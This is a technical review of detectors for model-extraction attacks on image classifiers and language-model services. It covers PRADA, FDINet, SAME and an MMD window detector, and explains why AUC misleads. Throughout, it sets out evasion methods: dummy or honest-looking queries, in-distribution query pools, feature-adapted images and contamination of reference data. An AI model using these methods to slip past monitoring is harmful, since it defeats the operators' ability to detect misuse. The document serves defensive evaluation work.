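They also considered an attacker who knows the algorithm and the threshold, and who sends dummy queries so that the distances between queries fit a bell curve. Hiding 1,600 Papernot queries to the digit classifier took 14,274 dummies. Across all the attacks, dummies added between 300% and 1,000% to the number of queries. The team calculated these numbers from suitable distances without making the images, and none of the four simple ways they tried of making them fooled the detector. The overhead is therefore a lower limit for this kind of evasion. Changing the step size can take far fewer extra queries, since T-RND escaped at two thresholds without any dummies, although a step size chosen for evasion may produce a worse surrogate.

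### Attacks without the spike

A detector can do badly in a new test because the attack lacks the pattern the detector checks for. This lowers the true-positive rate, and no threshold can restore it. A detector can also do badly because honest traffic has the pattern too, which raises the false-positive rate. The owner can reduce that rate by moving the threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks.

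Knockoff Nets queries the victim with ordinary photographs, so its queries lack the pattern PRADA detects. Juuti and colleagues (2019) assume an attacker with few real images, which excludes attacks of this kind. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up involving four of the same team, states that PRADA was not designed for Knockoff Nets and does not generalise to it.

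They also argue that an attacker with plenty of unlabelled images of the right kind would send the same queries as an honest customer, which would make detection ineffective. There were signs of this in the original experiments, where the surrogate reached about 93% fidelity with 50 real digits per class and no synthetic images. Those 500 queries would have looked just like the traffic of the MNIST clients that PRADA was supposed to let through.

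When presenting their rival detector, D-ADD, Mei and colleagues plotted PRADA's distances for two Knockoff attacks. One sent pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, and the other sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attackers' distances formed nearly the same curve as the honest clients', and W was only slightly lower. The algorithm should produce this result, because randomly drawn clothing pictures have no fixed step between them.

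ES Attack does use synthetic images, but PRADA missed those too, flagging none of the 300,000 that Yuan and colleagues tested from an attack on a digit classifier. They suggest that the images lie too close together for PRADA to detect because they start out as random noise. Closeness cannot be the reason, since PRADA's test statistic, W, does not change when all the distances shrink in proportion.

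The noise is a better explanation. Juuti and colleagues had counted clients who send random pixels as honest, and had found that the distances between their queries fit a bell curve well. Tramer also went unnoticed while it was sending noise. However, the 300,000 images came from the first five of the attack's 200 rounds, when they had had the least time to move away from noise, so PRADA might still have caught the attack later. Detection would have been slow, because checking those five rounds took about 33 hours.

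### Honest traffic unlike the stand-ins

Mei and colleagues also varied the honest traffic while keeping the attack the same, which separates the two causes of failure. In the table, AUC is the probability that PRADA scores an honest case as more normal than an attack case.

| Victim | Attacker's images | Honest clients' images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | MNIST test images | 0.63 |
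| MNIST | Clothing | USPS, all ten digits | 0.35 |
| MNIST | Clothing | USPS, seven of the digits | 0.57 |
| MNIST | Clothing | USPS, three of the digits | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 test images | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10, nine classes | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10, seven classes | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10, three classes | 0.98 |

Changing only the customers moves PRADA's AUC against the same clothing pictures from 0.35, which is worse than guessing, to 0.97, which most papers would call excellent. A researcher who happened to test with three digits would have concluded that PRADA detects Knockoff Nets.

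It is not obvious why fewer classes should help. Perhaps each class has its own typical distance, and mixing three gives a smoother curve than mixing ten, but then the nine-class result on CIFAR-10 should be lower.

PRADA can have an AUC of 0.35 and still raise few false alarms, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. USPS clients set off no alarms in the original evaluation, so honest and attack traffic may both score above the threshold, in which case PRADA would flag neither and miss the attack.

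The most recent test changed both the attacks and the honest traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied PRADA's original protocol to text. They measured distances between query embeddings instead of between pixels, and used 14 pairings of attack and honest traffic. In one pairing, the attacker sent text derived from Wikipedia to a model that classifies film reviews, and the honest users sent film reviews.

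PRADA flagged 51.6% of the honest streams and 49.0% of the attack streams, so it told them apart about as well as random guessing would.

The false alarms show that honest text often doesn't produce a bell curve. They are partly due to calibration. Juuti and colleagues advise every owner to set the threshold δ during a trial period with only honest traffic, and a threshold set that way on similar text should not flag half of it. But a lower threshold would also flag fewer attacks, and at the one tested, PRADA was no more likely to flag an attacker than a customer. Text attackers who fill in templates or copy sentences from an encyclopaedia don't move earlier queries by a fixed step, so there is no reason to expect the spike that let PRADA detect the Papernot attack. In the same paper's main comparison, a version of PRADA that was calibrated on honest text and raised alarms for deviations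 in either direction did better than the original.

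## FDINet and out-of-distribution detectors: AUC when the attacker adapts

PRADA ignores what a client's images show, yet a photograph of a shoe sent to a digit classifier is suspicious in itself. Out-of-distribution detectors flag such inputs, which look unlike the victim's training data. They assume that attackers will send them, and Kariyappa and Qureshi wrote in 2019 that existing attacks "invariably use out of distribution data". This assumption fits only an attacker who lacks images similar to the training data.

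*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector, FDINet, that measures how far a query's features inside the victim model lie from those of typical training images. D-ADD later also compared images by the victim's internal features.

### From features to a flag

The owner first picks K training images from each class that the victim classifies with high confidence. These are the anchors. For each query x, FDINet then

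1. notes the class c that the victim predicts;
2. measures the distance from x to each of that class's anchors at L layers of the victim, ‖Fˡ(x) − Fˡ(x_c,j)‖₂, where Fˡ gives the features at layer l and x_c,j is the j-th anchor;
3. feeds the K × L distances, which together form the feature distortion index, into a small neural network that votes "attack" or "honest";
4. averages the votes over a batch of 50 or 500 queries from the same client, and flags the batch if the share of "attack" votes exceeds a threshold.

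On CIFAR-10, with 100 anchors per class and five layers, each query produces 500 distances. The threshold is the average share of "attack" votes in honest batches plus three standard deviations. If those shares were normally distributed, about 0.13% of honest batches would exceed it.

Yao and colleagues tested FDINet on classifiers for everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB), celebrity faces (CelebA) and skin lesions (Skin Cancer). They ran six attacks of 50,000 queries each. JBA (the Papernot attack from the PRADA tests) and T-RND alter a few of the victim's training images, Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief select photographs from another collection, and DFME and DaST generate synthetic images. The table gives the share of 50-query attack batches that FDINet flagged.

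| Victim | JBA | T-RND | Knockoff | ActiveThief | DFME | DaST | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 1.7–4.1% |
| GTSRB | 90.3% | 90.4% | 100% | 95.6% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CelebA | 96.6% | 97.1% | 83.9% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 0–0.3% |
| Skin Cancer | 92.8% | 93.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 0% |

The paper calls these figures detection accuracy, but they must be true-positive rates. PRADA scores 0% in the same comparison without raising a single false alarm, which would be impossible if correctly passed honest batches counted towards the score. (PRADA's zero is no surprise, since 50 queries are too few for its test.)

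The results on synthetic images are the most impressive, because the small network learned to recognise attacks from ordinary photographs and had seen nothing like synthetic images in training. For three of the four victims, those photographs came from the same collection that the Knockoff and ActiveThief attackers used, though they were not the same images. An owner would need some luck to choose the same collection as an attacker.

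The FPR on CIFAR-10 is also 13 to 30 times the 0.13% that the threshold would give for a normal distribution. It varies between attacks, presumably because of noise, since honest traffic does not depend on the attack.

### Linking accounts that share an attack

FDINet has a separate test for attackers who split their queries over several accounts. Queries from the same attack should lie at similar distances from the anchors, so FDINet compares two accounts' distances using a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ. If it finds no significant difference, it labels the accounts as colluders.

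With few queries, a t-test detects only large differences, so it can miss the difference between unrelated accounts and make them look like colluders. The experiment avoided this problem by giving every account 50,000 queries, as many as a whole attack in the main test. An attacker who split that attack across 20 accounts would need only 2,500 queries from each.

Yao and colleagues report an accuracy above 91% with 2 to 20 colluders among 100 clients, calculated over pairs of clients. With 20 colluders, only 190 of the 4,950 pairs consist of two colluders, so a test that never reported collusion would classify about 96% of pairs correctly. The paper's formula can also be read as counting only pairs of colluders, which would make 91% a true-positive rate, reported without a false-positive rate. On either reading, an owner cannot work out from this figure how many honest customers the test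 would wrongly flag.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

All the rates in the table depend on the threshold. At a lower threshold, the detector catches more attack batches but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold falls. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal, while a perfect detector's curve runs straight up the left side and along the top.

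AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random attack batch scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counted as half. When the threshold is one honest batch's score, the TPR is the share of attack batches that score higher. Averaging this share over all honest batches gives that probability. It also gives the area, which *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) derives as an integral.

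For example, suppose three attack batches score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first attack batch scores higher than all four honest ones, and the other two each score higher than three. The attack batch therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

Averaging over all thresholds hides where the detector does well. Consider two invented detectors:

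- Detector A gives half the attacks a higher score than any honest case, and ranks the other half no better than chance. Its TPR is 0.5 + 0.5 × FPR.
- Detector B never separates attacks so cleanly, but catches all of them once its FPR reaches 50%. Its TPR is 2 × FPR up to that point.

Both have an AUC of 0.75.

| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 2% |
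| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

An owner who can tolerate a 1% FPR would catch half the attacks with A and almost none with B. B makes up the lost area at FPRs above a third, where it would flag too many customers for any service to use it. FPRs below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector could have an AUC of 0.99 and still catch no attacks at those rates.

Real detectors with nearly equal AUCs can also make different errors. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested PRADA and their own detector, also called FlowGuard, against MAZE, an attack that generates synthetic images. PRADA's AUC was 0.920 and FlowGuard's was 0.921. PRADA caught 84% of the attack queries with no false alarms, while FlowGuard caught 96.5% but wrongly flagged 17% of honest queries. PRADA's AUC also seems to come from a single threshold, because joining one point on the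 ROC plot to the two corners gives an area of (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is exactly 0.920 for PRADA's rates.

A detector with a higher AUC can have a lower detection rate. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) simulated attacks spread over 50 accounts in real chat traffic. One detector had an AUC of 0.97 and caught 70% of the attacks at a 1% FPR. Another had an AUC of 0.88 and caught 80%. The test covered only 24 weeks of traffic, so the ten-point advantage is uncertain, but the AUCs alone would have suggested that the second detector would catch fewer attacks. In a later test, a third detector separated the best-hidden attack from honest traffic with an AUC of 0.97, yet caught at most 4% of cases at its working threshold.

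For this reason, a paper should report TPR at a fixed low FPR. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made this argument about membership inference in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* and recommended an FPR of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did badly by that standard. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR end of the curve, and treats the full AUC as supplementary. The FlowGuard test had 200 honest queries, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%.

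### A detector that redraws the image

SAME, a detector presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, shows how much an AUC can leave out. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, score single images instead of batches. A network trained on the victim's data sees each query with parts hidden and tries to redraw the whole image, which it does badly for unfamiliar images. An auxiliary model then classifies the redrawn image. The score is

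S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖F_V(x) − F_aux(x̂)‖²,

where x̂ is the redrawn image, F_V and F_aux are the outputs of the victim and the auxiliary model, and α sets the balance. The second term is there for attacks like JBA, whose slightly altered training images are easy to redraw.

Besides AUC, Xie and colleagues report the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of attack queries. The results below are for 1,000 queries on MNIST and 6,000 on CIFAR-10.

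| Victim | Attack | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JBA | 0.933 | 27.4% |
| MNIST | Knockoff | 0.994 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | JBA | 0.809 | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff | 0.840 | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 0.976 | 12.5% |

The paper's text gives 0.925 for Knockoff on CIFAR-10, but its table gives 0.840. Even with an AUC of 0.976, the detector wrongly flags one in eight legitimate queries. The false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate is more informative than AUC, but most owners would rather limit false alarms and see how many attacks can still be detected.

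SAME's results also show that AUC does not depend on the base rate. As the share of attack queries in a CIFAR-10 test rose from 1% to 90%, AUC rose only from 0.87 to 0.89. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of TPR, rose from 0.51 to 0.96. Precision rises with the base rate for any detector that beats chance, though Xie and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the detector gets better when attacks are common.

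### The most that any detector can achieve

Some attacks are hard to detect however well the owner designs the detector. Let P be the distribution of attack queries and Q that of honest ones. At a given threshold, a detector flags a certain set of possible queries. Its TPR is the probability that P gives to this set, and its FPR is the probability that Q gives to it. The total variation distance between P and Q, TV, equals the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set, so

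TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

At best, then, the TPR is FPR + TV until it reaches 1. The area under that line gives a limit on AUC, which *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved for any two distributions:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of benign and attack queries is 0.1, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.595, and its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate can be at most 11%. A larger network or better features cannot raise these limits, which depend only on the two query distributions.

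Most ROC curves have an AUC below the limit. Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.75, although their largest gap between TPR and FPR, 0.5, would allow 0.875. A low limit therefore rules out good detection, but detection can still be poor when the limit is high.

The limit applies to whatever the detector judges, and it can judge many queries together. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out that for n independent samples the distance becomes

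TV_n = 1 − exp(−nI + o(n)),

where I, the Chernoff information, is positive whenever P and Q differ, and o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n. With enough queries, TV_n approaches 1 even if single queries are almost indistinguishable.

FDINet relies heavily on pooling results over batches of 50 queries. On CIFAR-10, its small network flagged up to about 35% of honest queries as attacks, far too many for judging queries one at a time. If it flagged 53% of Knockoff queries (an assumed figure) and its errors were independent, about 4% of honest batches and 80% of attack batches would contain the 24 flagged queries needed to exceed the threshold. Yao and colleagues reported 4.1% and 80.3%. Under these assumptions, pooling would have widened the gap between the flagging rates for attack and honest traffic from 18 to 76 percentage points.

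An attacker can shrink the distance again by mixing in honest-looking queries. If these make up a fraction m of the traffic, the attacker's distribution becomes (1 − m)P + mQ, and its distance from Q falls to (1 − m) × TV. The next table continues the calculation with the same threshold.

| Honest share of attacker's queries | "Attack" votes per query | Attack batches flagged | Honest batches flagged | AUC |
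|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 80% | 4% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 75% | 39.5% | 14% | 4% | 0.68 |

AUC falls much more slowly than the detection rate. When half the queries are benign, AUC is still 0.82, but two-thirds of the attack batches go undetected.

Yao and colleagues added honest images to each attack until FDINet passed the batches, and found that the attacker had to send 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. They report this as an overhead of about 250% to 581%, but those figures include the original queries, so the increase is about 150% to 481%.

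### Attackers with the right images

An attacker whose useful queries already look like those of honest users needs no padding. Atli and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the kind of image a victim model is meant to receive from the varied photographs that Knockoff Nets sends. For four victim models (birds, eye scans, traffic signs and CIFAR-10), it caught 93% to 99% of attack queries and wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of honest ones. The fifth recognised 256 everyday categories, 42% of which also appeared in the attacker's collection. For that model, the detector caught 63% of attack queries and wrongly flagged 44% of honest ones.

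If an attacker collects unlabelled images with the same distribution as the honest traffic, P and Q are identical and the total variation distance (TV) between them is zero. TPR then equals FPR at every threshold and AUC is 0.5, even when the detector scores whole batches. Atli and colleagues consider such an attacker realistic, since search engines and data vendors can supply images for almost any task.

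They expect the share of honest queries that pass to drop to 50% in this case. That may be true of a detector retrained against the new attacker, but an unchanged one would still pass 93% of honest bird photographs, and 93% of the attacker's.

### What moves when the attack changes

No adaptation by the attacker can change a detector's FPR if the threshold is fixed and honest customers behave as before, because the FPR depends on the threshold and the honest traffic. Adapting changes only the attack's scores, and TPR and AUC fall as those scores fall. An owner can therefore measure the FPR in advance and expect it to hold while customers' behaviour stays the same, but an AUC measured on known attacks applies only to those attacks.

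Yao and colleagues tested an attacker who alters each image slightly so that its features resemble those of a training image. The attacker has a few of the victim's training images but cannot see the victim's features, so uses a public network as a stand-in. The table shows detection rates for the two attacks that use natural photographs. The original test used batches of 50.

| Victim | Attack | Original | Adapted, VGG11 stand-in | Adapted, ResNet50 stand-in |
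|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff | 80.3% | 51.3% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 82.0% | 64.0% | 43.3% |
| GTSRB | Knockoff | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| GTSRB | ActiveThief | 95.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CelebA | Knockoff | 83.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| CelebA | ActiveThief | 97.1% | 96.3% | 82.0% |
| Skin Cancer | Knockoff | 88.7% | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| Skin Cancer | ActiveThief | 89.9% | 76.1% | 80.3% |

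The paper describes the decrease for Knockoff and ActiveThief as "slight", but a fall from 80% to 32% seems large. The FPR stayed between 2.8% and 6.1% on CIFAR-10 and was zero for the other victims. Yao and colleagues plot ROC curves for the original attacks but give no AUC values, so the loss of AUC is unknown.

Detection of the other four attacks never fell by more than about six points. That is encouraging for the owner, but the adaptation may have been weak. DFME's synthetic images were still caught at least 99.7% of the time after an alteration meant to make them look like training data to the victim, so the stand-in's features were probably a poor approximation of the victim's. The paper also does not measure how good a surrogate trained on the altered images would be. Adaptation can work against text detectors too. Liu and colleagues found that adapted queries cut detection from 84%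 to 70% in windows with 5% attack traffic.

FDINet can miss an attack even when the attacker has not adapted to it. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested FDINet on CIFAR-10 against MAZE and another synthetic attack, DisGUIDE. Its AUC was 0.988 against DisGUIDE but 0.488 against MAZE, which is no better than guessing. The FPR was 53% in both tests.

This was a single run by the inventors of a rival detector, with 200 attack and 200 honest queries, and it measured FDINet on individual queries instead of batches. That understates how well FDINet can detect DisGUIDE. It flagged every DisGUIDE query and 53% of honest ones, so an owner who pooled 50 queries and raised an alarm only when at least 80% were flagged would catch the attack with almost no false alarms. Pooling would not make FDINet effective against MAZE, where it flagged 54.5% of attack queries and 53% of honest ones.

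## Testing windows of language-model traffic: the 2026 MMD detector

Attackers often ask a language model questions that a customer might also ask, so judging queries one at a time works even less well than it does for images. Liu, Guo and Dong, whose June 2026 paper also supplied the results for PRADA on text, built a detector that instead measures how far a window of 1,500 queries, taken as a whole, differs from the service's usual traffic. The window may hold queries from one user or a mix from many.

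### Measuring the difference between two sets of queries

The measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) gives its square as

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and the kernel k scores how similar two items are. Here the items are embeddings of queries, and the usual form of the kernel is

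k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly the similarity falls off. The detector combines four widths, so it can register both broad and fine differences.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two attack queries, 0.4 between two honest queries, and 0.3 between an attack query and an honest one. Then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If attack and honest queries had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and MMD² would be zero. With this kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the owner does not have to predict how an attack will differ from honest traffic.

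For each incoming window, the detector

1. turns every query into an embedding;
2. draws 20 windows of the same size from a reference pool of past honest queries;
3. calculates MMD² between the incoming window and each of the 20, and averages the results;
4. flags the window if the average exceeds a threshold.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of 1,000 MMD² values, each calculated between two windows of honest queries, so setting it requires no examples of attacks. But MMD responds to any change in the traffic, including changes that honest customers cause.

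### Seven detectors on the same windows

Liu, Guo and Dong tested 14 pairings of attack and honest queries. Most of the attack queries were Wikipedia text or random words, and most of the honest queries came from public datasets such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions. Only one pairing used real chatbot conversations, on medical topics, as the honest queries.

They adapted six other detectors to the same windows:

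- Mahalanobis measures how far the queries lie, on average, from the centre of the honest embeddings, allowing for their spread.
- Pseudo-class energy sorts honest queries into clusters and measures distances to the clusters' centres.
- SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries within the window.
- DATE uses a network trained on honest text to spot replaced words, and averages its anomaly scores.
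- CAP measures how much of the embedding space the queries cover, a score borrowed from a defence that alters outputs.
- PRADA measures distances between neighbouring queries, as in its original version for images.

The table gives averages over the 14 pairings and three runs. Some of the rivals' averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual pairings. The last column is also calculated, and assumes that one window in 1,000 contains an attack and that attack queries make up 10% of that window.

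| Detector | FPR | TPR, 5% attack | TPR, 10% attack | TPR, 25% attack | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 24% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 92% | 0.6% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74% | 0.5% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93% | 0.5% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86% | 0.5% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 62% | 0.2% |
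| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58% | 0.3% |

MMD has by far the lowest FPR, and only Mahalanobis catches more of the windows with a 5% attack.

The paper reports an average TPR of 90.5% for MMD across windows in which attack queries make up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the traffic. MMD detects every attack window at the three highest shares, but its average over the 5% and 10% windows is 76%, slightly below the 77% for Mahalanobis. An average across shares describes a real service only if attackers use each share equally often, and nobody knows how often they use any of them.

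Detection rates also varied widely around the averages, depending on the pairing. At a 5% share, MMD caught every window when the attacker wrapped reading-comprehension questions in a template. It caught 4% when the attack text came from Wikipedia and the honest users sent questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions. It did equally badly with Wikipedia text when the honest users' questions came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. MMD has a smaller difference to measure when the attack text is closer to what customers send.

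Testing whole windows rather than single queries makes a large difference. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied DATE and Mahalanobis to single queries, as the methods' inventors had intended, DATE had an AUC of 0.495 and Mahalanobis 0.701. In their original tests on finding off-topic or anomalous text, DATE had reached 0.697 to 0.959 and Mahalanobis at least 0.976. Extraction queries evidently don't differ from ordinary queries in the way that off-topic text does.

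DATE's score may still carry information despite its average AUC of 0.495. In some pairings, DATE probably scores the attack text as more normal than the honest text, which pushes AUC below 0.5 and cancels out pairings where it scores the attack text as less normal. When the researchers let DATE flag windows with unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, its average TPR rose from 54% to 77% with no increase in FPR. MMD avoids this problem because it increases with a difference in any direction.

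### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a service receives 15 million queries a day, split into 10,000 windows, and ten of those windows contain a 10% attack. MMD would catch about nine of the ten and raise 30 false alarms. Mahalanobis would catch about eight and raise 1,400 false alarms. An analyst could check the 39 windows MMD flags each day, but would soon stop reading the roughly 1,400 that Mahalanobis flags.

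The paper's overall score, balanced accuracy, makes this gap look modest. It averages TPR with the share of honest windows that pass, which gives 95.1% for MMD and 87.4% for Mahalanobis. Weighting the two equally amounts to assuming that half of all windows contain attacks. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend discussing false alarms in relation to the amount of benign traffic, so that readers can see the workload. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this advice to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and finds that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have FPRs of around 1%. MMD's FPR is lower, at 0.3%, but three-quarters of its alarms would still be false.

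Even a correct alarm may not identify the attacker, because the detector tests windows of queries rather than accounts. If a window mixes many users, a 10% attack accounts for 150 of its 1,500 queries, and MMD does not show which ones. In the example, only about 2.4% of the queries in flagged windows would come from attackers. A company could not suspend anyone on that evidence, but it could use an alarm to decide which traffic to investigate.

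MMD's low FPR is partly due to how its threshold is set. The threshold is the 95th percentile of honest scores, so about 5% of honest windows should exceed it, but MMD flagged only 0.3%. This is probably because each calibration score comes from a single pair of windows, while each test score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less. When Liu, Guo and Dong used one comparison instead of 20, the FPR rose to 5.3%, close to the expected 5%, and average TPR fell by less than a percentage point. In the example above, an FPR of 5.3% would reduce precision to about 2%.

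Averaging is a sensible improvement that takes little computation. The rival detectors apparently had no such margin, so the differences in the table may reflect calibration as well as the detectors themselves. Setting every detector to the same FPR on honest traffic would separate these effects.

### Diluted attacks and contaminated references

When an attacker mixes in honest queries, the window's MMD from honest traffic falls in proportion to the share of attack queries, as total variation distance does. If that share is ρ, MMD² is ρ² times its value for a pure attack. With the invented similarities above, MMD² is 0.4 for a pure attack, 0.004 when 10% of the queries are attack queries, and 0.001 when 5% are.

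Two windows of honest traffic also differ by chance, and this noise in MMD² shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the window. Detection should therefore depend on nρ². Liu, Guo and Dong varied the window size on five of the pairings, and their results follow the order of nρ².

| Queries in window | Attack share | nρ² | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
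| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

By this rule, an attacker who halves the share of attack queries forces the owner to use windows four times as long. These windows take longer to fill, and the attacker keeps collecting answers in the meantime.

The detector also depends on a clean reference pool. If attack queries make up a share c of the pool and a share ρ of a window, the distance between the two is |ρ − c| times the MMD of a pure attack. A window therefore looks normal when it contains the same proportion of attack queries as the pool, and a window with no attack queries may look suspicious. The researchers tested this by adding attack queries to the pool and recalculating the threshold. The number in brackets is |ρ − c| in percentage points.

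| Attack share of reference | Honest windows flagged | 5% attack windows flagged | 10% attack windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% (0) | 59.7% (5) | 90.0% (10) |
| 1% | 1.1% (1) | 31.0% (4) | 88.6% (9) |
| 5% | 62.7% (5) | 0.3% (0) | 57.4% (5) |
| 10% | 93.9% (10) | 62.6% (5) | 0.0% (0) |

Cells with the same distance have nearly the same rate, whatever kind of window they describe. With 5% contamination, the detector flags 62.7% of honest windows and almost none of the windows with a 5% attack, so an alarm is evidence against an attack at that level.

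An owner would probably notice if most honest windows set off alarms. The 1% row is more worrying because the FPR stays at 1.1% while detection of a 5% attack falls by half. An attacker could cause this unintentionally if the attack is already under way when the owner collects the reference. Khilar found a similar weakness in other detectors on real chat traffic. A campaign that grew slowly during the calibration weeks cut the most robust detector's detection rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar advises providers to keep frozen copies of old reference data alongside the current data.

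### Detection and fidelity under adaptation

Liu, Guo and Dong measured both the detection rate and the surrogate's quality when they tested adaptive attackers, because queries that resemble honest traffic may be worse for training. They used MeaeQ, which picks passages of Wikipedia text as queries, to attack a classifier that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. One adapted version penalised a high MMD when choosing queries, and the other favoured queries close to honest ones.

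| Queries | TPR, 5% attack | TPR, 10% attack or more | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.38% | 78.33% |
| Penalty on MMD | 70% | 100% | 67.43% | 70.07% |
| Close to honest queries | 78% | 100% | 67.09% | 70.87% |

The better evasion lowered detection by 14 points and fidelity by 8. With two classes, random guessing would agree with the victim about half the time, so the surrogate lost well over a quarter of its agreement above chance. The attacker still faced a 70% chance of an alarm in every window. At a 5% share, each window holds 75 attack queries, so an attack of 750 queries would need ten windows. If each window had an independent 70% chance of detection, the attacker would have about a six in a million chance of escaping all ten.

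This result is encouraging for the owner, but it comes from one task and two attempts at evasion. The detection rates appear to be shares of 50 windows, the number used in the main test. If so, 84% and 70% are 42 and 35 windows, and the difference of seven could be partly luck. The task also suited the detector. MMD caught most 5% attacks on the film-review classifier even after the attacker adapted, but when BoolQ questions were the honest traffic, it caught only 4% of such attacks before any adaptation.

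Both adapted attacks also selected their queries from existing text. Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that a stronger attacker could rewrite queries or search a larger pool for ones that are both natural and useful. Their result shows that these two ways of evading MMD reduce fidelity, but it does not show whether a better way would.

Khilar also measured detection and gain together, using school maths problems and a small surrogate that initially solved very few of them. An easily detected campaign of 3,000 queries raised the surrogate's score by 10.4 points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. The size of the gap is uncertain because 4.4 points is only about 18 of the 400 test problems, and the experiment used only two training runs per campaign.

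The penalty disappeared for a surrogate that already had the skill. Another small model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts, mostly by learning how to set out its answers, and it learned this equally well from natural-looking prompts. The penalty for evasion therefore depends on what the attacker's model could already do. An owner who measures it on a weak surrogate cannot assume it will be the same for a strong one.

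### Natural-looking queries in short windows

In the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, MMD detected every batch from QEDKS and none from SeqKD. The failure on SeqKD is more credible because two of the detector's inventors, Liu and Dong, also worked on the benchmark and had an interest in the method doing well.

The benchmark's batches of 50 queries were one-thirtieth the size of the window in the June tests. They were large enough to detect QEDKS because every query in the batch belonged to the attack. With ρ = 1, nρ² is 50, well above the value of 15 at which the detection rate was 93.6% in June. QEDKS's templates and follow-ups also make its questions more similar to each other than to ordinary traffic.

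Four-fifths of SeqKD's pool were real chatbot prompts, and the rest came from 11 public datasets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. If honest traffic resembles the chatbot prompts, only a fifth of each batch was unusual, and nρ² was about 50 × 0.2² = 2. In June, nρ² values of 1 and 3.75 gave detection rates of 5% and 74%, so a miss here is not surprising.

The calculation is rough, because attacks differ in how far they lie from honest traffic, and questions from 11 datasets do not form one tight group. But it suggests that window size was part of the problem. Pooling all 1,000 SeqKD queries in one window would raise nρ² to about 40. A test with longer windows would show whether SeqKD's queries are really hard to tell from honest traffic or 50 at a time were too few.

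Longer windows would not help against an attacker who sent only the chatbot prompts, because the total variation distance between those prompts and honest traffic could be close to zero. Such an attacker would give up the 20% of queries aimed at particular skills, and nobody has measured how much worse the surrogate would be without them.

PRADA, which the benchmark also tested, caught one SeqKD batch in 20, missed QEDKS entirely and flagged one of the four honest batches.

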